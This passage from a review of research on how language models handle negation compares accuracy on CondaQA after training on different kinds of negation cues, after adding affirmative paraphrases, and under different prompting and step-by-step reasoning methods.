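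| Extra training before CondaQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1% |
| Sentence order, without negation | 63.9% |
| Single-word cues | 65.2% |
| Multi-word cues | 65.4% |
| All three types | 65.3% |
| Affixal cues | 68.0% |

Training on affixal cues appears to add 14 points, but training without any negation also added almost 10. Tan and Blanco conclude that extra ordinary training makes models worse, which was true of the Llama models but not of RoBERTa on this test. The starting score is also low, and the affixal result is only 3 points above Rezaei and Blanco's starting score of 64.9%.

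The advantage of affixal cues could come from their variety. "Not" makes up 42% of the single-word examples, while the most common affixal cue, "unable", makes up 10% of the affixal examples. Tan and Blanco therefore ran a second comparison with six cues of each type and the same number of examples for each cue. Affixal cues still did best on CondaQA, but for RoBERTa their lead over single words shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3. For both Llama models, the lead was 3 points or more over single words but almost zero over multi-word cues.

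Training RoBERTa on affixal cues raised its accuracy by about 14 points on passages with each of the three types of cue, so it learned more than how to recognize prefixes. The same training raised the accuracy of the largest model tested, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, only from 58.9% to 59.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Affixes are not always the hardest form of negation. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the models scored far higher with "incorrect" than with "not correct", mainly because they read the "not" questions in their ordinary conversational sense.

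### Removing the negation from the text

Another approach is to give the model the same information without a negation. In *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, Rezaei and Blanco (2024) had a program reword the negated sentence in each CondaQA passage and added the result to the text. For example, the program changed "The island became completely uninhabited" to "The island became vacant". Crowd workers who were asked only to paraphrase a negated statement removed the negation 40.5% of the time.

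| Added to the passage | Accuracy, larger RoBERTa | Paraphrases that kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% | – |
| The negated sentence again | 65.2% | – |
| An ordinary paraphrase | 65.7% | 90% |
| Affirmative paraphrase, first program | 67.1% | 64% |
| Affirmative paraphrase, second program | 66.4% | 83% |

The affirmative paraphrases helped more than ordinary ones, so negation must have caused some of the errors. But the gain is small, and the program that did best changed the meaning of more than a third of the sentences. Sometimes it left out the negated part, turning "the unpopular central government" into "the central government". A paraphrase that omits "unpopular" can't clarify what the word means, so at least some of the improvement must have another source. On several other tests, adding paraphrases also helped with items that contained no negation.

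Changing the prompt is simpler because it requires neither training nor a second program. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) tried prompts that warn the model about negation or assign it a persona. The best of these raised accuracy by about 3 points overall and by 25 points on one type of item, which they call distractor negation. But the results were unstable when they reordered the prompt without changing its meaning.

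Asking models for written reasoning has worked very well in some tests and poorly in others. Combined with worked examples, it raised the accuracy of two GPT-3 versions on NeQA to 98%. But in *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that dozens of models still made errors when reasoning step by step about words with a built-in negation, such as "implausible".
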